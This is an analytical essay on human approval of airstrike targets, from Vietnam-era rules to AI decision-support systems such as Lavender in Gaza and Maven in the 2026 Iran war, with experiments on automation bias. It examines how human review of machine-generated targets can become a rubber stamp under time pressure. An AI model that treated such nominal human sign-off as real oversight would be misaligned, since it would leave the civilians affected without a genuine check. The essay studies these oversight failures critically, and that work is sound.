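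Pilots broke the same rule in September 1963, when Viet Cong mortars hit the airfield at Soc Trang. Four Americans took off within five minutes and attacked what appeared to be muzzle flashes, and the Viet Cong withdrew. Their group's commander commended them for defending the base but pointed out that they had flown without a Vietnamese crew member or a controller, and could not positively identify a target in supposedly friendly country. He added that accidentally killing one friendly person could offset a victory over a thousand of the enemy. The pilots may well have guessed right about their target, but that December, Army helicopters supporting an outpost at night reportedly fired on friendly forces after similarly failing to identify the target.

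These cases show that the rules could stop a strike and that crews sometimes ignored them, but not how often a province chief reviewed a request and refused it.

General Creighton Abrams, who commanded American forces in Vietnam in 1970, thought approvers needed better information more than they needed tighter rules. In the first half of September that year, American aircraft killed or injured friendly Vietnamese civilians in seven incidents, six of which involved Army aircraft. Abrams called for "more thorough target evaluation and clearance prior to engagement" and warned that further restrictions could endanger aircrews and hurt combat operations.

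Better answers took time to get, though. Admiral Harry Felt, the American commander in the Pacific, argued in 1962 that ground troops already fighting guerrillas were the surest means of identifying them. But guerrillas rarely stayed in one place long enough for this, and he complained that waiting for "footsore troops" had greatly limited the use of air power in earlier wars. He proposed better radio contact between aircraft and the ground, which would at least have given pilots a second observer's account of the target.

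Delay can also make the information behind an approval out of date. Vietnam Veterans for Factual History's *The Rules of Engagement in the 2nd Indochina War* gives fifteen days as the average time between the discovery of a target in Laos and permission to strike it. The group wants to show that the rules hampered American airmen, and Elder and Melly describe a much quicker route for urgent strikes, so the figure may apply only to planned targets or an earlier period. Still, a truck park photographed on the first day may be empty by the fifteenth, or refugees may be sleeping in it. If the approver takes that long and doesn't ask for a new photograph, she may approve a worse strike than the one she would have approved at once.

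### Cambodian officers in place of the embassy

The United States already had a model in Laos for putting a civilian in charge of approval. The embassy in Vientiane validated all targets and operating areas, confirming that aircraft could attack them. To allow immediate strikes, the ambassador had delegated part of this authority to his air attaché, guides on the ground and controllers who flew with Laotian observers. He still decided on B-52 raids and on planned targets outside the areas he had already cleared.

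An embassy has its own diplomats and contacts, so it can learn things that an air force doesn't tell it. But it may want the strikes as much as the air force does. Ambassador G. McMurtrie Godley approved strikes in most of Laos, but every strike in a buffer zone along the border with North Vietnam needed the consent of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington. At the end of 1969 he lobbied to bomb supply routes in the zone. The Joint Chiefs quoted the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, as reluctant to widen the authority because of the political risks. Godley replied that 100,000 pounds of enemy ammunition and supplies crossed the zone each day and that the risks were "worth the gamble", and the Joint Chiefs opened part of the zone to strikes.

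American forces entered Cambodia in May 1970 to attack North Vietnamese and Viet Cong bases. Planning was so secret that Seventh Air Force began its detailed work only days beforehand. It had no time to agree on rules for Cambodia, so it told its pilots to follow those for South Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs then drafted a plan for a longer bombing campaign. Following the pattern used in Laos, the plan required the US embassy in Phnom Penh or its representatives to validate every target. Abrams preferred something closer to the South Vietnamese system and proposed that Cambodian, South Vietnamese and American officers meet to work out the procedure. The order issued on 24 May removed the embassy from the normal procedure. Five days later, the officers met in Saigon and agreed that the Cambodian army would validate the targets.

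Cambodian officers had the obvious advantage of speaking the language. One with the authority to validate targets was always on duty at Seventh Air Force's control centre. At least three more, stationed at Pleiku in South Vietnam, flew as observers with American controllers and could validate a target on the spot. This made approval fast. But the campaign covered all of Cambodia east of the Mekong and north of Route 13, and so few men can't have known every village in it. From the air, an observer saw much the same things as the American beside him.

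Seventh Air Force apparently doubted this arrangement, because it later required its own control centre to approve any strike on a built-up area and treated the observer's consent as a recommendation. The second approval may have stopped some hasty decisions. The control centre's officers were much farther from the village than the observer was, so whether they added new facts depends on what information they could consult.

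Cambodian officers also approved roads and rivers in advance. Along a Category A route, which supposedly had no friendly people, traffic or dwellings, aircraft could attack targets, including suspected ones, up to 1,000 metres to either side. Category B routes were used by both friendly people and the enemy. Aircraft could strike motor vehicles and motorboats there by day, and at night any moving boat as well. These targets had to be within 500 metres of the route and more than 500 metres from any inhabited village. Before the first strike, and periodically afterwards, other aircraft dropped leaflets and made broadcasts warning friendly people not to travel at night or use a motor at any time.

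In May 1971 the Cambodian army put every motorable road and waterway in the original bombing area into Category B, unless it was already in Category A. From then on, an airman over one of these roads only had to decide whether a vehicle had an engine, so a family fleeing the fighting by truck would have looked like a target. Treating the driver as an enemy assumed that everyone else had received the warnings and been able to obey them.

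The embassy in Phnom Penh did supply useful information about Cambodia's ancient monuments. After inquiries about possible damage to them, Secretary of State William Rogers obtained a list of sites through the embassy. Cambodian cultural authorities identified 15 at first, and the list eventually reached 98. The agreement of 29 May allowed a strike on a listed site if the Cambodian army requested it and validated the target. Within two weeks, a new rule banned all strikes within 1,000 metres of a listed site and required aircraft under fire from such a place to leave rather than shoot back.

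The list was a good source of independent information because it came from people with no stake in the strike and any planner with a map could apply it. It suited temples especially well because they don't move.

By 1973 the bombing had come close to Phnom Penh, which Pol Pot's communist forces were besieging. Reporters in the city could see that bombs had destroyed many nearby villages. General John Vogt, the American air commander, answered that the villagers had already fled into the city, and that his forces used infrared sensors and other intelligence to work out which villages were occupied. The Intercept's *Excerpts from an exclusive archive of US military documents* include an official summary of the dispute.

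Vogt's answer deserves some weight, since sensors gave his staff a source of information separate from the Cambodian units that wanted help. But a heat sensor can show that people are in a village without showing whether they are soldiers or civilians who refused to leave. Refugees from those villages, by then in Phnom Penh, might have known. An interviewer could have asked them which villages had emptied and who had stayed behind, then compared their answers with the target list.

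### The school in Minab

On the first day of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images showed that the building had once been inside the installation's perimeter. A wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016.

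The wall suggests an explanation. A target record made before the wall was built would have placed the building inside a military compound, and an approver who checked a strike request against that record would have found that the two matched. By 2026, the record would have been at least about ten years out of date.

This is only an inference, because the images show changes on the ground, not what was in the file. A missile aimed at the base could have strayed, someone could have entered the wrong coordinates, or an analyst could have known about the wall and still taken the building to be military. A new photograph would expose an outdated record, but it wouldn't prevent a missile from straying. This evidence doesn't establish the cause or who, if anyone, checked the target data.

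It is even less certain what part artificial intelligence played, if any. Livingstone reports that a Ukrainian drone developer thought the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but that is an outsider's reading and doesn't establish that software proposed the school as a target. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress at a hearing that September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Their warning may be right whatever happened in Minab. An out-of-date record would mislead a human analyst in the same way as a program, though a program can put more such records in front of an approver in a day.

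### Who could have supplied the missing fact

If an old record did cause the Minab strike, the error was in one respect the easiest of these to catch, because the wall had stood for about a decade. Anyone who compared an old satellite image with a recent one could have seen it, as Amnesty's analysts did afterwards, and a resident of the town could have said what was on the other side. A list of schools kept by someone outside the targeting staff would have done for this building what the list of 98 sites did for Cambodia's monuments, if it was kept up to date. Checking the record again against the database it came from would not have caught the error.

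A photograph would have helped less in Quang Ngai or along the Cambodian roads, where the approver needed to know who was there that day and whose side they were on. That information had to come from someone on the ground, such as a village official, a patrol, or a driver who had used the road that morning. In South Vietnam the province chief was the natural person to collect such reports, which is presumably why the rules gave him a say. The Cambodian army might have done the same in districts where it still had people. Both had the least information where the enemy was strongest, and an approver in that position can honestly say only that she doesn't know who is there or whose side they are on.

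Even an approver who checks only the form of a request can catch outdated facts if the file has to state when someone last photographed the building and who last saw the people in it. With no other source, she can still refuse a request that rests on a ten-year-old picture or an expired forecast about a zone. She has to trust the requester about the dates, but an auditor can later prove that a date was false. A claim such as "the Viet Cong control this area" is harder to audit because it may be an honest mistake that nobody can trace. Project CHECO and Elder and Melly describe in great detail rules about distances, weapons, altitudes and crews, to which a rule about how recently someone had observed the target would have added one line.

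Even complete information about the intended target would not have let the approver prevent the worst error of the 1973 bombing. A B-52 crew was using a radio beacon in the Cambodian town of Neak Luong as a reference point and should have calculated an offset from it to the real target. They failed to do so, bombed the beacon and killed more than a hundred civilians. To catch the mistake, a second person would have had to check the offset in the aircraft, after the approval and before the bombs were dropped.

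## How many requests and how much time: approving machine-generated targets

An approver who has good sources of information also needs time to consult them. The total review time is the number of requests multiplied by the time spent on each. If 1,000 proposed targets arrive in a day and each review takes 30 minutes, the headquarters needs 500 hours of review, or 42 people working twelve-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in less than six hours.

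Suppose the headquarters has 1,000 targets to review and ten reviewers, who together work 120 hours a day. At 30 minutes per target, they can review 240 a day. The headquarters could find more reviewers, leave the other 760 targets for later or drop some of them. If it can do none of these and still wants an answer on all 1,000 that day, the reviews can average at most 7.2 minutes.

The number of faulty requests that reviewers miss then grows faster than the total number of requests. Suppose 10 percent of requests are faulty, and each minute of reading gives a reviewer roughly a one-in-ten chance of noticing a fault, so her probability of noticing it within *t* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/10). (These figures are invented.) With 240 requests a day, the ten reviewers miss about one of the 24 faulty ones. With 1,000 requests, they miss 49 of 100. With 5,000, they have 86 seconds for each request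 and miss about 433 of 500.

Decision-support systems (software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for a human to decide on) can add requests without adding reviewers. In a 2021 book, "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom journalists later identified as the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Software that speeds up only the finding makes the approval bottleneck worse.

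### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) bombed the Gaza Strip much faster than in earlier wars. By its own count, the IDF attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes three of the digital tools involved. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, generates lists of buildings to attack. Lavender rates people by their suspected links to armed groups, and "Where's Daddy?" purports to determine when a target is in a particular place.

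Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that Israel had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 in a day. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by the Israeli publication +972 Magazine, quotes him and an unnamed member of the army's targets division, who said that the staff worked from a checklist, had "no time to delve deep into the target" and believed that their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated.

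A second investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), draws on six unnamed intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. In earlier wars, they said, an officer who proposed killing someone at home had to cross-check evidence that he was a senior member of Hamas's armed wing, find his address and establish when he was there. This was feasible for a few dozen commanders. In October 2023 the army decided to treat every member of the armed wing as a target, whatever his rank. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people. According to the officers, humans acted in roughly this order:

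1. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. They judged 90 percent to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army let officers adopt the lists without researching each name.
2. Officers set the rating above which a person became a target.
3. An officer checked that the person was a man, for instance by listening to his voice, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.
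4. An officer entered the name in tracking software such as Where's Daddy?, which sent an alert when the man appeared to be at home.
5. Officers chose a bomb and compared the expected civilian deaths with a fixed limit.
6. The air force bombed the house, on several occasions without anyone having confirmed in real time that the man was inside.

A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target at the third step and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

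The workload explains why an army might want such a short check. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. But the workload doesn't explain B.'s own day very well, since even 90 checks would have taken him only half an hour. He may have had a great deal of other work, but it seems at least as likely that the check was short because the protocol required nothing more. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that some soldiers reportedly had "only 20 seconds" per target, which suggests a deadline. B., however, described what had become the normal procedure once officers found that Lavender was right most of the time. The difference matters because adding staff would ease a deadline but would not make the protocol require a longer check.

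Another officer thought careful verification was worth the time only for senior commanders. Those strikes carried higher stakes, since the army sometimes authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill one commander. But B. also said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, which would mean that analysts knew the least about the targets they checked the least.

The third step, checking that the target was male, could not catch the most common error either. According to B., most of Lavender's errors arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. If a tenth of the 37,000 were misidentified, that is 3,700 people, and the check would have ruled out hardly any of them.

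The true error rate may be higher than 10 percent. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings. The sample did not measure the error rate among names added later by a lower cut-off. A source who had worked with the data scientists said that Lavender's training data included civil defence workers, whom the scientists had loosely labelled as Hamas operatives. The staff who checked the sample may have used an equally loose definition of affiliation.

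Someone did exercise judgement at the first step, when the army approved Lavender as a whole. That approval may have been substantive, since the army would presumably not have adopted the lists if half the sampled names had been wrong. It then worked as a blanket approval, and if the officers' account is right, the later approval of each name involved no real check of who the person was.

The civilian limit at the fifth step had more effect. Two sources put it at 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. said that when the army lowered it to five for a time, attacking became really difficult, because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. Comparing the expected deaths with the limit takes seconds, but it stopped strikes. It could stop them only if someone had counted the people in the house, and B. said that in the first week nobody really did.

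A numerical limit can also replace judgement, so that a file an approver might once have refused passes automatically. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that in his time the army did not always approve strikes on houses where it expected five civilian deaths. Another source said that once a general directive set the limit at five, officers could act on every file at or below that number.

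### The IDF's denial and the limits of anonymous testimony

The IDF rejects this account. In its reply to the *Guardian*, with which +972 had shared the officers' testimony, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one.

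In a longer statement, the IDF (2024) described the checks its procedures require. A trained analyst must identify each target after examining the sources behind the software's suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then consults other professionals and decides whether to strike. Someone must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each strike, and the procedures forbid approving strikes by category.

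Much of this describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did, so both accounts can be accurate if people ignored the rules. But the accounts conflict directly on whether the army applied the same limit on civilian deaths to every strike on a junior militant without weighing each case, and on whether its software predicted who was a militant.

There is evidence of prediction from outside the six interviews. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described a system that found dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. His staff ranked the results and chose a threshold, and he stressed that people made the decisions. The magazine describes the system as similar to Lavender, so it may be a different system. Even so, the lecture makes a blanket denial of prediction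 hard to accept, though it doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a name.

Testimony from six officers with first-hand experience is good evidence that a practice existed where they served, and several admitted things that reflect badly on themselves. One said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. But officers might exaggerate a machine's role to reduce their own responsibility, and nobody outside the newsrooms can question them.

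Their testimony can't establish how common the practice was, or rule out a later check by a lawyer or commander whose work they never saw. The 20-second figure appears to come from B. alone, and legal and policy writers have repeated it many times without adding evidence. The sources also disagree about dates. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, but others put the general approval of Lavender's lists at about two weeks in. One said that a few weeks later the army extended the tracking to everyone Lavender had marked. If the first source is right, few such strikes can have followed the general approval.

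So for some period, some officers probably approved junior targets with almost no check on who they were. The number of strikes that resulted is unknown, and the 37,000 figure is the number of people marked, not the number bombed.

### Iran, 2026: the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 with Google as a partner. Democracy Now! recounts that Google left after thousands of its employees protested, and that the data company Palantir took over. The resulting Maven Smart System combines imagery, sensor reports and other intelligence. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes what such systems do for different users. An officer responsible for artillery and missiles might see a list of likely threats, their priority and the units best placed to attack them. Once the officer has decided, the software can also write and send the orders.

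The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go very well. By 2022 a 20-person team there was using it for targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for Maven.

If output stayed the same, human time per target fell by 99 percent. People had presumably spent much of the lost time copying information between systems, but some of the 1,980 people no longer needed may have noticed mistakes while handling the files. Defense News' *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets* (2024) reported that the Army wanted to go further, to 1,000 targets an hour with a team of 20 or fewer. That would leave at most 72 seconds of human time per target for all work, including approval.

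In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven ran Anthropic's large language model, Claude, and helped generate and prioritise targets, according to War on the Rocks. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 afterwards.

US forces struck fewer targets than that. AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, cites reports of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to strike 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose confirmed that the declaration was authentic in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Shoker and Dorsey give more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The table divides the time available by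 the number of targets, assuming that approvers work around the clock and each handles one at a time.

| Published figure | Time per target, one approver on duty | Time per target, ten on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 2,000 targets struck in 96 hours | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes |
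| 5,000 targets processed in a day (capacity) | 17 seconds | 2.9 minutes |

War on the Rocks uses the first of these results, 86 seconds, to argue that militaries did not build their review processes for that pace. However, the figure is calculated, not measured. No public figures show how long US officers spent on each approval in Iran, how many of them could approve strikes, or how many requests they refused. They may also have approved many of the first day's targets before the war began. Fourteen minutes would be enough for some targets, such as a radar site in open desert, and far too little for others.

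Commanders have spoken mainly about who decides. On 11 March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when. He added that AI tools could turn processes that used to take hours or days into seconds. DefenseScoop's report of his statement shows that he meant sifting data so that leaders could decide faster. Tech Brew misreported this as a claim that the decisions themselves now take seconds. In April, Cooper told reporters that humans were "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

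These statements establish that a person had the formal right to decide, but not that the approvals were substantive.

Faster software could improve approval decisions. General Joseph Votel, who held Cooper's post from 2016 to 2019, said his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. If software adds that information to the file, the approving officer can make a better decision in the same time.

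The gain depends on how accurate the software is. Tech Brew reports that, as of 2024, Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects in US military tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In 1,000 objects, that is about 400 mistakes instead of 160, and reviewers would need time to find the extra 240. Language models have changed the system since then, and misidentifying an object isn't the same as requesting a strike on it, so these rates can't be applied to the targets struck in Iran.

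### Whether the scrutiny happens earlier

A quick final approval can be more than a formality, provided someone else with the power to stop the strike has already examined that particular target and the facts have not changed since. The American general who approved a strike on an isolated oil well after asking his lawyer one question had little more to find out.

Armed forces do have such earlier steps. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a 72-hour cycle in which US staffs develop and nominate targets, choose weapons for them and assign aircraft. In British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. War on the Rocks gives the example of a commander who is a lawful target but is taking part in secret ceasefire talks. An adviser who already knows about the talks can mention them in one sentence.

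Reviewing targets before a war also gives reviewers more time for each one. If ten reviewers had spent thirty days on the first 1,000 targets in Iran, working twelve hours a day, they could have given each target 3.6 hours. We could then infer almost nothing about the care taken from when the bombs fell. But information can go out of date between the review and the strike, as may have happened with the school in Minab.

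The officers' testimony about Gaza contradicts this defence. They say the 20-second check had replaced a long investigation rather than followed one. The IDF points out that the officers who identify targets do not decide whether to strike them. But if the commander relies on the analyst's identification, and the analyst relied on the machine, nobody has checked who the man is.

The defence is harder to judge for Iran because Maven also speeds up the early steps. According to GZERO Media, Manson explained that the process beneath commanders' decisions now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. The workload calculation applies at every stage. If developing a target takes four analyst-hours, 340 targets a day need 1,360 analyst-hours, and a 20-person team on twelve-hour shifts has 240. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see AI as an opportunity to shorten the 72-hour cycle too,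 while keeping human judgement in it. Whether AI can do both depends on how much of the 72 hours is spent on scrutiny rather than on spreadsheets.

The Pentagon has claimed that software can speed up the scrutiny itself. In an Army exercise, a civilian-information layer for Maven and an AI assistant reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent, which would reduce a 30-minute check to 54 seconds. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the claim and that a faster check is not necessarily more accurate. They also report that the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, which developed these tools, shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025.

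More time doesn't help an approver who can see only the machine's conclusion. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar argues that when a system turns data into a finished target profile, the person who authorises it makes only a "nominal input", because the context that gave the data its meaning is gone. Villar accepts that people can exercise real judgement with software that only displays the information gathered. An officer who sees only a rating of 87 learns nothing more in half an hour than in 20 seconds. With access to the intercepts and photographs behind the rating, the officer might use that time to discover, for example, that a phone was borrowed.

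A command's response to running out of approved targets is also revealing. B. described superiors who shouted for more targets and officers who responded by accepting lower ratings. In July 2026, after two weeks of further US strikes around the Strait of Hormuz, Cooper told his superiors that his forces had mostly exhausted the designated targets and recommended a halt, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and Cooper had other reasons, including the damage already done to Iran's ability to attack ships. But a command that stops when its list runs out is at least not lowering its standards to keep up the pace.

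### Records that would settle it

The most useful record would follow each target from the first suggestion to the strike. For each stage, it would show who handled the file, when they opened and closed it, which underlying sources they looked at, and what they changed or refused and why. It would also include the machine's original output, the threshold in force that day and the number of reviewers on duty. Target-review software could store most of this automatically.

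For Gaza, an inspector could read the files on a random sample of the junior militants whom the air force bombed in October and November 2023. If analysts opened the intelligence behind most of the names and rejected some, B.'s experience was unusual. If most of the files show that an analyst only played one voice recording for a few seconds, analysts mostly skipped the checks the IDF describes.

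For Iran, the inspector would first need to establish when each of the first day's targets was approved. If the approvals were spread over the preceding months, the 86-second figure would be irrelevant to those strikes. The inspector could then count the targets that lawyers and analysts removed before the list reached a commander, and compare refusal rates on quiet and busy days. If reviewers refused 5 percent of similar requests when they had half an hour for each and almost none when they had two minutes, time pressure would be the likely reason.

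These records would have to stay secret, but a military inspector or a legislative committee with security clearance could examine them and publish the totals. The US military did something similar for a single strike after an American drone killed civilians by mistake in Kabul in 2021, when investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. War on the Rocks warns that this kind of inquiry fails if nobody can trace how an AI system nominated a target, so the software has to record the basis for each nomination at the time.

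## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

Records of real strikes could show how long an officer looked at a file, but would seldom show what the officer would have decided without the machine's recommendation. An experimenter can find out by asking people for their own judgement, giving them advice that is sometimes wrong, and then asking again. People can err through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject it even when there is good reason to trust it.

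### Random advice about simulated targets

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play drone operators. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said it could be wrong, but participants didn't know that its opinions were random. It disagreed with them half the time, whether or not they were right.

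| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement, the online participants did worse than chance. When a random adviser disagrees with someone who is right 65 percent of the time, the adviser is wrong 65 percent of the time, so deferring to it is worse than guessing. The drop in accuracy was limited to trials with a disagreement, and overall accuracy fell to about 63 percent in the laboratory and 53 percent online.

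Participants gave some thought to the robot's advice. They were more reluctant to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, and those who kept their answer had been more confident in it to begin with. In the laboratory, people who switched to the robot's answer were no more confident afterwards than before, at about 48 on a scale of 100. Many of them apparently decided whether to kill based on an answer they still doubted.

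Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might reasonably have ignored an adviser that disagreed with them so often, but participants would have had trouble telling from the disagreements that it was unreliable. Someone who is right 72 percent of the time would disagree with a 90-percent-accurate adviser on about four trials out of 12, compared with six for the random one, and nobody told participants which answers were correct. Online participants also rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Switching to the robot's answer is sensible for anyone who believes the robot is better, but their mistake was to believe it without evidence. An officer who doesn't know her targeting system's error rate could easily make the same mistake.

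The task was a memory test that did not resemble military procedure, as the researchers acknowledge, and participants could not look at the marked image again. The experiment shows how readily people defer to a machine's recommendation when they are unsure and cannot check it.

### Knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an earlier and much larger experiment, in which people received advice they could check. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with only 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft and some of its features hidden. On most of these rounds, they then received an identification from either an AI algorithm or a human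 analyst and could change their answer. The experiment randomized whether this advice was correct.

Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI by combining quiz answers, exposure to the subject and practical experience. People with the least background changed their answers after advice from an AI 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The differences are modest, and few people were at the top of the scale. Only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly.

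A lower rate of switching isn't necessarily better, because half the advice was right. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected an error, rather than introducing one, rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people choose when to take advice, as well as how often.

Across all advisers, participants switched on 23 percent of the rounds with advice, but those rounds include ones on which the adviser agreed with them. Since random advice disagrees about half the time, they switched in perhaps 45 percent of disagreements, and this is the better figure to compare with the reversal rates in the drone experiment.

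### Officer cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. On the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. In a statistical model that used only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

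These rates also seem to include trials in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that people were as accurate in these rounds as during practice, when cadets got 77 percent right and civilians 52 percent. Cadets would then have abandoned a correct answer about 10 percent of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, and civilians about 35 percent.

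The cadets resisted bad advice much better than the civilians, but it's less clear why. With only two possible answers, the civilians' score of 52 percent was barely better than guessing, and people who can't identify an aircraft have little reason to trust their own judgement over the advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, which suggests that skill isn't the whole explanation. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training in AI probably helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, by which time many more people had used AI tools.

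The study's finding on algorithm aversion is weaker. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, and concludes that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. But the total for cadets, 516 trials, is about what we'd expect if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). The study counts anyone who didn't switch as rejecting the advice, so the 44.4 percent apparently includes many trials in which cadets were right from the start and had no reason to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

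Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) report an Australian experiment with trainee officers who controlled a simulated remote gun in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the set-up in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each of 81 trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels measurably changed the trainees' decisions.

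With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The labels also named only objects, and identifying a rifle doesn't establish whether the man holding it intends to use it. But the researchers' explanation, that the trainees trusted what they could see, fits well with the drone experiment, in which people relying on a fading memory of an image usually deferred to the machine. An approver who can study clear video may therefore be harder to mislead than one who sees only the software's rating.

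### When reviewers distrust the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, has the largest military sample. Its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was especially clear when participants expected heavy civilian harm, and it disappeared when they received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study.

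This is good evidence against the assumption that military reviewers automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's, but weaker evidence that they catch the machine's mistakes. In a hypothetical example, reviewers approve 80 percent of the bad strikes that officers propose and 70 percent of those that software proposes. They trust the software less but still approve most of its bad strikes. If they are just as suspicious of its good proposals, they will reject some of those too.

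The effect of the extra detail can be read in two ways for the same reason. According to the abstract, explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. The explanations improved the review if they helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones. If people simply approved more of everything, the explanations only made the software more persuasive.

The Israeli results and the account of the officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names can both be true. He described a procedure the army had adopted, whereas the experiments measured what individuals were inclined to do. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, errors will follow even if no individual is biased towards machines.

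People also express distrust when asked. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of the participants advised by a robot reported following it blindly. But people may not notice how much advice has swayed them. The drone experiment could measure that influence only because it had recorded participants' first answers.

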